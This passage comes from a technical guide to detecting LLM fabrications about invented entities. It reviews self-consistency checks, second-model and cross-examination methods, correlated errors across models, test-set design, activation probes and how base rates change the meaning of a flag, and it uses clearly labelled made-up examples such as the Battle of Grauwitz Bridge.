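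Correcting the errors was harder still. The uncertainty-based methods corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they caught, but only 2 to 4% of the confabulations. Methods that supplied outside information corrected about 20% of confabulations.

Detectors that read a model's internal activations did better on confabulations than on semantic illusions, whatever the number of rewordings. Detectors that relied on expressions of doubt in the model's answers did worst on confabulations, which contain none. These comparisons involve only two to four methods each, and some methods belong to more than one group. *HACK* found a similar pattern, though. Classifiers trained on internal activations kept most of their accuracy on errors the model made with high certainty, while methods that relied on the model's certainty lost much of theirs. Training a classifier on extra examples of such errors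 improved it slightly more.

### What carries over to things that don't exist

Simhi, Ganesh, Kim and their colleagues all studied questions about real things, and some of their results mean something different for invented ones.

Kim and colleagues' scheme never counts "I don't know" as a right answer. But for the Battle of Grauwitz Bridge, that answer warns the user almost as well as a denial would. The three categories therefore reduce to whether any wording makes the model doubt or deny that the battle took place.

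Rewording the question may not be enough. "In which war did the Battle of Grauwitz Bridge take place?" and "Which war was the Battle of Grauwitz Bridge part of?" mean the same thing, and both assume that the battle happened. Kim and colleagues' test would exclude a question about whether it happened, because that question has a different meaning, but it may be the only one that exposes the invention. Jung and Gonen found that GPT-OSS usually denied that invented events existed but often gave locations for them, which suggests that such a model could repeat an invention under ten rewordings and deny it when asked directly.

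The effect of allowing "I don't know" probably carries over to invented battles, since models have learned even less about them than about obscure facts. It is unclear how many false alarms this would cause, because Kim and colleagues classified only wrong answers, and their results do not show how often the instruction made models doubt correct ones. Suppose a model expresses doubt in 10% of its answers about an invented battle and 3% of its answers about a real one. If the user samples ten answers about each battle and treats at least one doubtful answer as a warning, the user catches 65% of the inventions and wrongly suspects 26% of the real battles. If the user requires at least two doubtful answers, the figures fall to 26% and 3%.

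The detectors' bias toward expressed uncertainty would do more harm with invented entities, because the right response to those is to decline. These experiments did not address whether internal activations distinguish invented names from real ones.

Simhi and colleagues' percentages do not apply to consistent fabrications about nonexistent entities, because they cover facts the model was shown to know. *HACK* puts confident errors made without knowledge in a separate category, "uninformed guess". These fabrications belong in that category, and neither paper measured how common they are.

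### Exposing a repeated invention

The following procedure suits a name for which several samples have already agreed. Each step uses fresh sessions.

1. **Ask whether the thing exists.** Use a neutral question that allows "cannot tell". A "no" is a good reason to stop and look the name up.
2. **Remove what the question supplies.** Leave out the date, the place and any description. If the model has learned about the thing, it can usually supply these itself.
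3. **Reword the question about ten times.** Change the introductory text as well as the question, and let the model say that it doesn't know.
4. **Ask for details that the name does not suggest.** Choose ones that any account would include, such as who won a battle or who commanded each side. Samples may disagree about minor details even when the thing is real.
5. **Look up what remains.** Agreement on arbitrary details suggests that the model has learned something, but it may have learned a falsehood.

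For Grauwitz Bridge, suppose the model answers yes to the first question. The user then drops the year and asks, "What was the Battle of Grauwitz Bridge?" Without 1759, the question gives the model much less information, and five samples might place the battle in 1759, 1813, 1866, 1813 and 1945. In that case, the earlier samples agreed on the Seven Years' War because the user's question included the year. If all five samples gave the same year, the user could next ask for the enemy commander.

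The evidence for these steps is uneven.

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Asking about existence | Jung and Gonen tested it on invented names, but not specifically on names whose details the model repeats |
| Removing the date and description | Reasonable, but untested |
| Ten rewordings, with "I don't know" allowed | Kim and colleagues tested it on real facts only |
| Changing the introductory text | Simhi and colleagues showed that it changes answers about known facts; its effect on inventions is untested |
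| Details the name does not suggest | Agrawal and colleagues tested one such detail, a paper's authors; others are untested |

The user should do the final lookup personally if possible. When Ganesh and colleagues gave models passages from Wikipedia, many errors disappeared, but some that had been stable began to change with the prompt, because different wordings retrieved different passages. A model that searches for Grauwitz Bridge might find a page about a real battle nearby and attach the battle's details to the invented name.

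## Checking one model with another

When a model gives the same invented answer every time, a second model can help detect the invention because its guesses don't depend on the first model's probabilities. Suppose the first model always gives 2004 as the year the conference Methods in Intelligent Human began. A second model that spreads its guesses evenly over twenty years, including 2004, will contradict it 95% of the time. If the second model has learned the same associations and answers 2004 half the time, a single answer from it will contradict the first model only half the time.

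Models repeat the same wrong answer often enough that checking one model with another is worth trying. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, every sample had the same meaning on 39% to 99% of wrongly answered questions, depending on the dataset. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) studied five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*. When a model's own samples agreed, the other models disagreed with it more on wrong answers than on right ones.

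References give the most direct evidence about entities that do not exist. Naser found that 16.5% of the titles produced by only one model matched a real publication, compared with 87.4% of titles produced by two models and 95.6% of those produced by three or more. Some of his prompts included lists of real papers, which probably inflated the higher figures. Most pairs of models also had few titles in common, so a title that only one model mentions may still be real.

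### Rewording the question and asking a second model

*SAC3* gives an example of each way in which self-consistency can mislead. ChatGPT repeatedly gave the wrong answer when asked if pi is smaller than 3.2. On a question about a US senator, its first answer was right but several later samples were wrong. The remedy is to vary both the question and the model:

1. The first model answers the question.
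2. A model writes ten rewordings, then checks that each one means the same as the original.
3. The first model answers each rewording once.
4. The second model answers the original question and each rewording once.
5. A model compares each new question and answer with the original pair, and records 0 if they mean the same and 1 if they do not.

Comparing question-answer pairs avoids mistaking a "yes" and a "no" for a contradiction when the questions are worded differently. Answering "no" to "Is 3691 prime?" means the same as answering "yes" to "Does 3691 have a factor besides 1 and itself?"

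The score is Q + λ(M + QM), where each term measures disagreement with the first model's original answer. Q is the first model's average over the rewordings, M is the second model's result on the original question, and QM is the second model's average over the rewordings. The weight λ reflects how far the user trusts the second model, and the experiments mostly set it to 1. Suppose the first model answers 2004 under nine of ten rewordings, while the second gives another year for the original question and for eight of the ten rewordings. With λ = 1, the score is 0.1 + 1 + 0.8 = 1.9 out of a possible 3. Without the second model, it would be only 0.1. The second model matters more for invented names than for arithmetic, because every faithful rewording still assumes that the conference exists.

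The main test used GPT-3.5 as the first model and two open models, Falcon 7B and Guanaco 33B, as the second. It used 250 questions from HotpotQA, whose questions often require combining two facts, and 250 that people had typed into Google. The researchers marked GPT-3.5's answers by hand. The figures are AUROCs multiplied by 100.

| Method | HotpotQA | Google questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ten samples from GPT-3.5 | 74.2 | 70.5 |
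| Rewordings only | 81.3 | 77.2 |
| Falcon 7B only | 83.0 | 67.5 |
| Guanaco 33B only | 88.0 | 72.7 |
| Rewordings and Falcon 7B | 84.5 | 77.1 |
| Rewordings and Guanaco 33B | 87.0 | 77.2 |

On the Google questions, the second model added nothing to what the rewordings had achieved. On HotpotQA it added three to six points.

The paper reports much larger gains on questions about prime numbers and senators, where rewording alone raised the AUROC from 65.9 and 56.1 to above 99. These tests were easier than they look, because every number was prime, no senator fitted the description, and the researchers wrote the wrong answers themselves. A model that just tended to answer "yes" to the reworded prime questions would have scored very well.

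### An examiner and an examinee

Lawyers cross-examine witnesses to try to expose contradictions in false accounts. *LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023) applies this method to language models. One model, the examiner, questions another, the examinee, about a single claim.

1. The examinee states its answer as a claim.
2. The examiner reads the claim and writes questions, which the program passes to the examinee one at a time.
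3. The examiner reads the answers and decides whether to ask follow-up questions, for up to five rounds.
4. The examiner rules that the claim is correct or incorrect.

The examiner's ruling is the only score. The examiner used neither word in 9 to 15% of examinations, and the program treats those claims as rejected. A second version runs the whole examination three times and rejects the claim if at least two rulings go against it.

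The examination below is made up. The claim is that Methods in Intelligent Human first took place in 2004.

| Examiner's question | Examinee's answer |
|---|---|
| Who founded the conference? | Karl Lindner, while he was a doctoral student |
| How often does it take place? | Every two years |
| Which meeting was held in 2010? | The fifth |
| When did Karl Lindner finish his doctorate? (follow-up) | 1991 |
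| Where was the 2009 meeting? (follow-up) | Zurich |

A conference held every two years starting in 2004 has its fourth meeting in 2010, not its fifth, and has no meeting in 2009. Lindner could not have founded it as a student in 2004 if he finished his doctorate in 1991. The examiner should rule the claim incorrect. Questions about dates, intervals and counts are useful because the answers constrain one another, whereas the founder's name and the city of Zurich would never have contradicted anything.

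Cohen and colleagues drew 1,000 questions from each of four collections of factual questions. In two of their three settings a model examined itself, and in the third ChatGPT examined Meta's LLaMA 7B. The table gives F1 scores for finding wrong claims in the third setting. The first row is calculated from LLaMA's error rates.

| Method | LAMA | TriviaQA | Google questions | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
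| Rejecting every claim | 63.1 | 68.1 | 79.7 | 85.8 |
| Cut-off on LLaMA's word probabilities | 64.0 | 68.4 | 63.9 | 58.6 |
| One examination | 73.0 | 75.2 | 71.7 | 78.8 |
| Three examinations | 78.1 | 78.5 | 78.7 | 82.5 |

LLaMA got most of the Google and PopQA questions wrong, so a program that rejected everything would have matched or beaten the examiner there. The method looked better when ChatGPT examined its own claims. Three examinations scored between 79.1 and 85.4, compared with 50.7 to 65.2 for the best simpler method and 32 to 71 for rejecting everything.

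The simpler methods included asking the model if it was sure but did not include comparing samples, so the gain over a self-consistency check is unknown. Part of the benefit may come from repetition, since running the examination three times added 3 to 10 points for GPT-3 and LLaMA. Leaving out the follow-up questions lowered results by at most 4 points compared with a single examination.

### Calling the second model only when the first is unsure

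Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Verify when Uncertain*, first measured how much self-consistency checks could still improve. They trained a neural network to predict errors from the agreement between every pair of ten sampled answers, and existing methods already came close to its performance. The network did better when it also used a second model's answers, sometimes even when the second model was the weaker one.

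Their score uses a small entailment classifier that rates pairs of answers from 0 to 1. Disagreement is 1 minus the average rating. D(self) compares ten samples from the first model with one another, and D(cross) compares them with ten samples from the second model. The combined score is:

(1 − λ) · D(self) + λ · D(cross)

Suppose all ten of the first model's samples give 2004 and the second model mostly gives other years, so that D(self) is 0 and D(cross) is 0.9. If λ is 0.5, the combined score is 0.45. For a real conference that both models consistently date correctly, both terms are close to 0. With an ideal classifier, the ten varied dates in the semantic entropy example (four for 2004, three for 1998 and three single years) have a D(self) of 0.72 and, if D(cross) is still 0.9, a combined score of 0.81.

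To save computation, Xue and colleagues also propose a two-stage version. The program accepts an answer if D(self) is below a low cut-off and flags it if D(self) is above a high cut-off. It calls the second model only when D(self) falls between the two, and then it decides by D(cross) alone. The user has to set the cut-offs on questions with known answers.

They tested this version on SQuAD, TriviaQA and the Google questions, with five open models in 20 pairings. The table shows the results with Llama 3 70B as the second model.

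| Questions | Largest gain in AUROC over self-consistency | Questions sent to the second model for 70% of the gain | For 95% of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 0.10 | 48.5% | 86.5% |
| TriviaQA | 0.10 | 43.0% | 78.5% |
| Google questions | 0.07 | 39.5% | 72.0% |

A gain of 0.07 to 0.10 is several times what most refinements of semantic entropy achieve. The savings are more modest, because keeping nearly all of the gain requires calling the second model for at least about three quarters of the questions.

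When an entity is invented, the two-stage version can miss details that the first model fabricates consistently. If all ten samples say 2004, D(self) is 0 and the program accepts the date without consulting the second model, which could expose the error. The combined score avoids this problem because it always uses both models. For unfamiliar names, a user who needs to limit calls could reverse the rule and consult the second model when the first one's samples agree, since varying samples are already a warning. Xue and colleagues did not test the reversed rule.

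### When the examination misses a false claim

An examiner has to notice that a fifth meeting in 2010 doesn't fit a conference that meets every two years. Cohen and colleagues read 96 examinations and found that ChatGPT broke claims into smaller logical questions in about 75% of cases, compared with 10% for GPT-3. They think this difference may explain why ChatGPT was the better examiner. They warn that the method may work less well with models below about 10 billion parameters. Small models have improved since 2023, however.

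Even a good examiner can miss a false claim if the examinee's answers are consistent with it. In about 80% of the examinations where the examiner accepted a false claim, the examinee had answered at least one question falsely. For example, one examinee's claim was that an octahedron has eight vertices (it has six). When asked for the number, it answered eight again, and nothing in the conversation contradicted the claim.

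The examinee also has its claim and earlier answers in its context, which makes it easier to keep its answers consistent. If it had answered that the conference meets every year and held its fifth meeting in 2008, the examiner would have found no conflict between those dates. Asking each question in a fresh session should make consistency harder, but Cohen and colleagues did not try this.

The examiner also rejects some correct claims. In about 45% of these cases, the examinee had answered one of the questions incorrectly. For example, a model may correctly state when a conference began but invent its founder.

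### A second model that knows less

A weak second model may have learned nothing about a real but obscure conference, in which case it will invent a date and contradict a true answer. In the *SAC3* test on Google questions, comparison with Falcon 7B's answers separated right answers from wrong ones less well than comparison with GPT-3.5's own samples (67.5 versus 70.5).

Refusals cause a different problem. When that paper tested only false claims about senators, rewording the question for GPT-3.5 caught 97.0% of them, while checking against Falcon 7B caught 21.0% and checking against Guanaco 33B caught 45.6%. The researchers say the rates were low because Falcon and Guanaco often declined to answer, which the scoring apparently didn't count as disagreement. As with semantic entropy, a user should count refusals separately.

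Five answers from the second model are easier to interpret than one. Suppose the first model always says 2004:

| Second model's five answers | Reasonable reading |
|---|---|
| All say 2004 | Both models learned the date, or both infer it from the name |
| All give the same other year | At least one model is repeating something false |
| The years vary | The second model hasn't learned the date, and the first may have invented it |
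| Most decline | The conference may not exist, or the second model may not know it |

The last two readings do not settle the question. Asking the second model for the dates of a few real conferences of similar size gives a useful comparison. If the dates it gives for those also vary, its disagreement about the suspect name means little.

### Models that make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared hundreds of models' published answers to multiple-choice questions on two leaderboards, Stanford's HELM and one run by Hugging Face. For each pair of models, they counted how often the wrong answers matched on questions that both got wrong.

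In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) made the same comparison between OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and three Claude models on 46 graduate-level science questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports how often the models that failed a legal question all chose the same wrong option.

| Comparison | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| HELM, 71 models | 60% | 33% |
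| Hugging Face, 349 models | 42% | 13% |
| GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67% (10 of 15) | 31% |
| GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71% (10 of 14) | 38% |
| GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 | 50% (6 of 12) | 27% |
| Colombian law | 87% | – |

Ding's counts are very small, and the result for Opus could be luck. Some of the official answers may also be wrong. But on average, GPT-4.1 gave the shared errors in about 85% of its samples and the Claude models in about 78%, so comparing samples from a single model would have given little reason to suspect them.

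Using models from different companies reduces shared errors only modestly. In the study by Kim, Garg and colleagues, two models from the same developer matched on their errors 2 to 7 points more often than other pairs did. On HELM, the match rate was also about 5 points higher when one of the two models was more accurate by one standard deviation. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company has announced a connection.

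Matching rates do not show how often both models are wrong at once, which also affects the user's risk. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure that accounts for this. Each model answers a question five times, which gives 25 pairs with one answer from each model, and the measure counts the pairs in which both models give the same wrong answer.

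These figures probably overstate the agreement on open questions, because a multiple-choice question has only a few wrong answers. They also concern real subjects, whereas *Shared Imagination* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) tested invented ones. Thirteen models wrote multiple-choice questions about concepts they had made up, marked one option as correct, and then answered one another's questions.

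When the models answered, they chose the marked option 54% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. They chose it 86% of the time when the model that wrote the question had first written a paragraph about the concept, which the answering model never saw. The marked option was often the longest, which partly explains the result, but always choosing the longest option would have scored below 86%. Models released before ChatGPT did little better than chance. Zhou and colleagues suspect that newer models tend to choose the marked option because of their training text.

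Different models can also invent the same name without being given any options. Programmers install packages, which are ready-made software, from public registries. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) found 104 nonexistent package names that all five of its models had suggested. Package names are short and follow familiar patterns, while paper titles are longer and can take many more forms, which may be why agreement between models was much better evidence in Naser's test. About 1% of the invented package names appeared in a registry within six months, so a recent listing is not proof that the model had learned a real package.

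### When a second model is worth its price

The way to use a second model that takes the least computation is to ask it the same question and compare the answers by eye. The table lists the number of model calls made after the first answer. The figures for cross-examination are estimates based on an average of seven questions.

| Procedure | First model | Second model | Writing and comparing |
|---|---|---|---|
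| Five answers from a second model | 0 | 5 | By eye |
| *SAC3* with three rewordings | 3 | 4 | 11 |
| *SAC3* with ten rewordings | 10 | 11 | 32 |
| One cross-examination | 7 | 7 | – |
| Three cross-examinations | 21 | 21 | – |
| Disagreement within and between models | 10 | 10 | Small classifier |

The *SAC3* experiments found little benefit beyond five rewordings, and the paper suggests two to four. The added computation depends as much on the size of the second model as on the number of calls. Xue and colleagues estimate that checking every answer from a model with 7 billion parameters against one with 70 billion adds ten times the original computation. Checking half of the 70-billion-parameter model's answers against a model with 13 billion adds about 9%.

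A second model is most useful when the first model's samples agree on details that the entity's name doesn't suggest and the user has no catalogue or registry to consult. If the samples vary, the user already has a warning and the extra calls add little. Cross-examination is the hardest of the three procedures to justify, because nobody has shown that it works better than drawing five samples.

The second model should come from another developer and have a different base architecture, but it should know the subject about as well as the first. A much weaker model makes different mistakes, but it also raises more false alarms on obscure entities. Guanaco 33B did better than Falcon 7B in every comparison above, and Xue and colleagues got their best results from the strong Llama 3 70B when cost was no concern.

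Agreement between two models is stronger evidence when the models are less alike. Suppose the first model's samples agree on the dates of 100 conferences, half of which are invented, and the second model gives the same date for 70% of the real conferences. If it also gives the same date for 10% of the invented ones, 88% of the conferences the models agree on are real. If shared associations raise that 10% to 50%, the figure falls to 58%, only slightly above the 50% before the check.

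Taking a vote among more models does not solve this. On the Colombian legal questions, a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the majority often outvoted it. When one capable model answers that it can find no such conference and the others give a date, the user should look up the conference before trusting the majority.

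## Testing a detector on invented and real entities, and setting its threshold

Comparing samples or asking a second model measures disagreement, but the user still has to decide how much disagreement is enough to distrust a name. Published results rarely help with that decision, because nearly all of them come from questions about real things. Anyone who plans to rely on a detector should test it on a few hundred names, half invented and half real, and use the results to choose the threshold.

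### Building the test set

The invented names should resemble the ones the detector will check in use. Jung and Gonen's benchmark supplies invented names for events, works, places and technical terms. Anyone testing a detector for court cases or medicines will have to make up their own in a similar way.

Each invented name needs a real partner of the same type and field that few people have written about. The partner for the invented name Methods in Intelligent Human should be a small workshop. Famous partners make the test too easy, because a detector that flagged every unfamiliar name would look excellent. Suppose a detector gives four invented conferences suspicion scores of 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The AUROC is 1 if four famous conferences score 0, 0, 0.1 and 0.1, but only 0.75 if four obscure workshops score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.85.

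Obscure real entities to pair with the invented ones are easiest to find in a complete list, such as a library catalogue or a database of conference proceedings. Drawing from it at random avoids a bias towards names the tester already knows. Each real entity must also predate the model's training cutoff, since the model cannot have learned about, for example, a workshop first held after that date.

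The tester then has to check that the invented names don't match anything real. An exact search in quotation marks can miss a match, as Agrawal and colleagues' search engine did with at least one real title. It is safer to also search the register for that type of entity and to try abbreviations, translations and other word orders. If a real name differs from an invented one by only a word or two, the invented name can stay in the test with a note that a model may give it the real entity's details every time. The list should stay private, because if published it could end up in search results and in the training text of later models.

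This design tests names that a user supplies. To test names that the model makes up itself, such as references, the tester has to collect the model's own output and look up each item.

### Counting misses and false alarms separately

Suppose a tester asks a model for the first year of 100 invented and 100 real conferences, with the same wording for both, and runs a detector on the answers. These counts are made up:

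| Outcome | Invented names | Real names |
|---|---|---|
| The model declines to answer | 40 | 10 |
| The model answers and the detector flags the answer | 45 | 18 |
| The model answers and the detector passes the answer | 15 | 72 |

The detector misses 15 of the 60 inventions it checks (25%) and wrongly flags 18 of the 90 answers about real conferences (20%). Declined questions have their own row because refusals distort the scores of methods that compare samples.

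A single accuracy figure doesn't show the balance between missed inventions and false flags. If a refusal counts as right for an invented name and wrong for a real one, this system handles 157 of 200 names correctly. A detector that missed 5 inventions and flagged 28 real conferences would also get 157, but would suit a very different user.

Two detectors with the same AUROC can catch different shares of fabrications at the same false alarm rate. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, semantic entropy and a simpler score based on word probabilities both had an AUROC of 0.71 on long answers by Llama 3.3 70B. When the threshold for each was set to wrongly flag 10% of the real details, semantic entropy caught 39% of the fabrications and the simpler score caught 30%.

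A small test gives only a rough estimate of a detector's error rates. If a detector flags 2 of 20 real names, its actual false alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 30%. If it flags 10 of 100, the range narrows to about 5% to 18%. The tester should also choose the threshold on one half of the names and measure errors on the other half, because a threshold tends to perform better on the names used to choose it.

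### Why scores from question-answering tests do not carry over

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares 16 detection methods on 17 collections of tasks, including trivia, mathematics, summaries and programming. One collection contains questions that the accompanying passage cannot answer, but none focuses on things that do not exist. GPT-4o-mini marked each answer as correct, hallucinated or an abstention, and the researchers left abstentions out of the scoring, although abstaining is the right response to an invented name.

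The table gives average AUROCs, multiplied by 100, over the eight question-answering collections.

| Method | What it needs | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Text | 68.5 | 63.0 | 61.9 | 64.4 |
| SelfCheckGPT with entailment | Text of five samples | 73.7 | 69.8 | 62.6 | 62.9 |
| Semantic entropy | Five samples with probabilities | 62.5 | 66.0 | 59.0 | 58.7 |
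| Perplexity (average word probability) | Probabilities | 76.0 | 71.2 | 66.6 | 67.2 |
| Self-verification | Probabilities | 71.6 | 68.5 | 76.9 | 73.9 |
| SAPLMA, a trained classifier | Internal activations and marked answers | 81.0 | 76.0 | 80.9 | 74.0 |

The ranking depends on the model. SelfCheckGPT beat self-verification on both Llama models and lost to it by 11 points or more on both Qwen models. The trained classifier did well everywhere, but Li and colleagues trained and tested it on questions from the same collections. Farquhar and colleagues found that such classifiers do worse on unfamiliar questions.

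Results for a single method and model also vary from test to test. With Llama 3.1 8B, semantic entropy scored 62.5 here, compared with 91 on trivia questions alone and 65 on long medical answers in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*. The tests also differed in sampling and marking, so the questions are not the only cause of the variation. None of the three scores predicts how the method would do on invented conferences.

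A detector can give correct answers higher suspicion scores than wrong ones. *HalluScan* found this in three of the six methods it tested, including semantic entropy, on 600 answers from models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Self-verification did best, with an AUROC of 0.688, followed by a comparison of five samples at 0.638.

Li and colleagues report more than 500 scores across methods, models and types of task. Many are between 50 and 52, but none is below 50. This would be unlikely unless the evaluation flipped scores below 50, for example by reporting 48 as 52. If it did, some methods that look slightly useful would mislead a user who applied them as described.

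### A test with invented people, diseases and citations

The closest published match to the design described above is by Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*. They wrote 200 questions, 100 of them answerable:

| Type of question | Number |
|---|---|
| **Answerable** | |
| Geography, science, history and mathematics | 80 |
| True but hard to believe, such as the cube shape of wombat droppings | 20 |
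| **Unanswerable** | |
| Fictional people and papers | 25 |
| Fictional historical events | 25 |
| Invented citations | 25 |
| Future, private or impossible matters | 25 |

Four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters (OLMo-3, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Mistral) answered every question, for a total of 800 responses.

**Stated confidence.** When Mason and Anand asked the models how confident they were, the models gave moderate confidence on facts they got right and the highest confidence on plausible inventions. The AUROC ranged from 0.28 to 0.36, which is worse than guessing (0.5). Reversing the score, so that high confidence counts as a warning, would give 0.64 to 0.72, but relying on this would be unwise because they report only the range, not the results for each model or type of question. On Li and colleagues' questions about real things, stated confidence scored above 0.5, though those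 scores may have been reversed.

The **per-token entropy** score needs only one answer. It measures how evenly the model spread its probability over the possible next tokens at each step and combines these values across the answer. It had an AUROC of 0.757, compared with 0.63 for response length, and no combination of text features exceeded 0.70. Mason and Anand estimate that exporting the entropy adds about 2.4% to the computation.

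The 0.757 measures how well entropy separates answerable questions from unanswerable ones, not true answers from invented ones. The models handled 75.8% of all questions correctly, counting a refusal as correct when a question had no answer. Even if they got every answerable question right, at least half of their responses to the unanswerable ones must have been correct, and therefore not fabrications.

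Mason and Anand also simulated a user who can check only 10, 20 or 30% of the answers and picks those with the most suspicious scores. Any checked answer that turns out to be a fabrication becomes an abstention. The rows for random and perfect selection are calculated by assuming that every checked error gets fixed.

| How the user picks answers to check | 10% checked | 20% checked | 30% checked |
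|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | 75.8 | 75.8 | 75.8 |
| At random (calculated) | 78.2 | 80.6 | 83.1 |
| By length | 79.2 | 82.8 | 87.6 |
| By entropy | 81.7 | 86.7 | 90.2 |
| By entropy, with a lookup for citations | 81.1 | 87.7 | 91.8 |
| Perfectly (calculated) | 85.8 | 95.8 | 100 |

Entropy outperformed length by 2.5 to 3.9 points. When 10% of answers were checked, about 59% of those selected using entropy were wrong, compared with 34% using length and 24% at random. A user who checked 30% of answers would still miss about two in five errors.

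Mason and Anand report that the models produced invented citations with lower entropy than real ones, the opposite of the pattern the score relies on. Their explanation is that a model can fluently write something in the form of "Smith et al., 2024", whereas recalling a real reference involves specific details. They recommend looking citations up. The finding matters because invented references are so common, but their list of questions includes 25 invented citations and no real ones, so it is unclear what they compared.

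The paper is also inconsistent about whether fabrications in general have low or high entropy. It describes them as low in entropy in its explanation of the method and in one chart caption, but as high in another caption. The tables don't resolve this because none of them gives entropy by question type. The reversal on citations makes sense only if other fabrications have high entropy. Anyone who uses this score should first check on their own test set whether fabrications score high or low.

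The results have three other limitations. The answerable questions were mostly about common knowledge, such as the capital of France, so entropy may partly have separated familiar subjects from unfamiliar ones. The first automatic marker was only 68.8% accurate, and its replacement relied partly on Qwen3 4B, one of the models under test. Tony Mason, a co-author, agreed with the new marker on 75 of the 80 responses he marked himself. Most of the work also used small models. Five other models, with up to 671 billion parameters, had AUROCs from 0.65 to 0.88 with a rougher version of the score.

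Mason and Anand also offer a proof that text alone cannot be enough. They imagine asking a model what a Dr Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded. The model should answer if the study exists and abstain if it doesn't. A model that responds the same way in both cases cannot do the right thing in both with a probability above one half. The proof is sound but proves less than it seems to, because it assumes that the study's existence doesn't affect the model. If the study exists, the model may have read about it in training, and its sampled answers may agree.

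### False alarms on real names

Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, studied false alarms within biographies. For their dataset, HalluEntity, they divided 157 biographies written by ChatGPT into 18,785 short pieces and labelled about 15% of them as hallucinated. They call all of the pieces entities, although many are ordinary words and phrases.

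They tested five scores based on word probabilities. The table shows the results with Llama 3 8B supplying the probabilities and each score at the cut-off that gave its best F1. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Score | AUROC | Fabrications caught | Flags that were right | Accurate pieces flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of each word | 0.57 | 74% | 18% | About 60% |
| Entropy at each word | 0.57 | 86% | 17% | About 74% |
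| Probability, counting only changes of meaning | 0.57 | 100% | 15% | 100% |
| Probability, weighted by importance to the sentence | 0.67 | 51% | 26% | About 26% |
| Focus, which scores only keywords and carries suspicion forward | 0.78 | 66% | 38% | About 19% |

The third score did best by flagging everything, which is another reason to report false alarms separately. Focus was clearly the strongest, but its 19% average understates how often it flags accurate names, because the average includes words such as "is" and "to", which Focus ignores. In one biography it flagged a correct film title, *A Bronx Tale*. Names are often less predictable than other words, even when the model has learned them.

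The scores also failed where fabrications were most common. Only 9% of the first six words in a sentence were hallucinated, compared with 36% of the last six, but the probabilities indicated more confidence towards the end.

Across six model families, the larger version usually improved a score by less than 0.01. All five scores had an F1 of only about 0.2 on biographies with few fabrications.

These results do not apply directly to self-consistency checks. Yeh and colleagues excluded semantic entropy because it gives no score for individual words. The probabilities also came from open models run on ChatGPT's text, and Manakul and colleagues found that probabilities from a substitute model work noticeably worse than a model's own.

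### Probes that read the model's activations

A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each number in a model's internal activations by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the current token belongs to a fabricated detail. It needs no extra samples because the model already computes the activations while generating its answer.

*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* compared probes with semantic entropy. The table shows the results for Llama 3.3 70B. "Caught" is the share of fabrications detected when 10% of the accurate details trigger a false alarm. The stronger probe also adds a small set of trained adjustments to the model (LoRA).

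| Method | Long answers: AUROC | Caught | Medical answers: AUROC | Caught | Trivia: AUROC | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 39% | 0.60 | 26% | 0.81 | 55% |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 65% | 0.87 | 65% | 0.95 | 86% |
| LoRA probe | 0.90 | 72% | 0.91 | 71% | 0.98 | 95% |

The probes' training data included no medical prompts from that collection. On trivia, the gap was smaller for Llama 3.1 8B, where the linear probe scored 0.92 and semantic entropy 0.91.

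Probes need more preparation than sampling. The user needs access to the model's activations, which ordinary chat services don't provide, and many labelled answers. The researchers trained on about 25,000, although smaller runs with 2,000 per model also worked well. Claude Sonnet 4 labelled each name, date and citation by searching the web. When the researchers inserted 904 errors into passages based on Wikipedia, the model caught 80.6% of them but also flagged 15.8% of the correct details. Short trivia answers are much easier to label, but probes trained only on those scored about 0.10 lower on long text.

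If the web search found too little information to decide, the researchers labeled the detail as fabricated. Real details about an obscure entity, such as a small workshop with few traces online, could easily get this label, so the probe may have learned to flag obscure real things along with invented ones. Testing the probe on invented names paired with obscure real ones would show how often this happens.

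The prompts asked about real subjects, so the models added the fabrications themselves. No experiment in the paper asked a model about an invented name. The paper cites interpretability research that found activation patterns linked to whether a model knows an entity, which is some reason to expect that probes would also work on names from users.

Someone without access to a model's activations could pass its text through an open model that has a probe. In a test with five models, the AUROC was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of what the probe achieved on its own model's text. Detection was harder when the text came from a larger model, perhaps because the larger model had learned facts that the smaller one had not.

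### How the share of invented names changes the meaning of a flag

Suppose a detector catches 80% of invented names and wrongly flags 20% of real ones. If a user checks 1,000 names and 5% are invented, the detector flags 40 of the 50 invented names and 190 of the 950 real ones, so only 40 of its 230 flags (17%) are right. If half of the names are invented, it flags 400 invented names and 100 real ones, and 80% of its flags are right.

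The general formula for the share of flags that are right is

c·b / (c·b + f·(1 − b))

where b is the share of names that are invented, c the share of inventions that the detector catches and f the share of real names that it wrongly flags.

| Invented names in 1,000 | Inventions flagged | Real names flagged | Flags that are right | Unflagged names that are invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 190 | 17% | 1.3% |
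| 200 | 160 | 160 | 50% | 5.9% |
| 500 | 400 | 100 | 80% | 20% |

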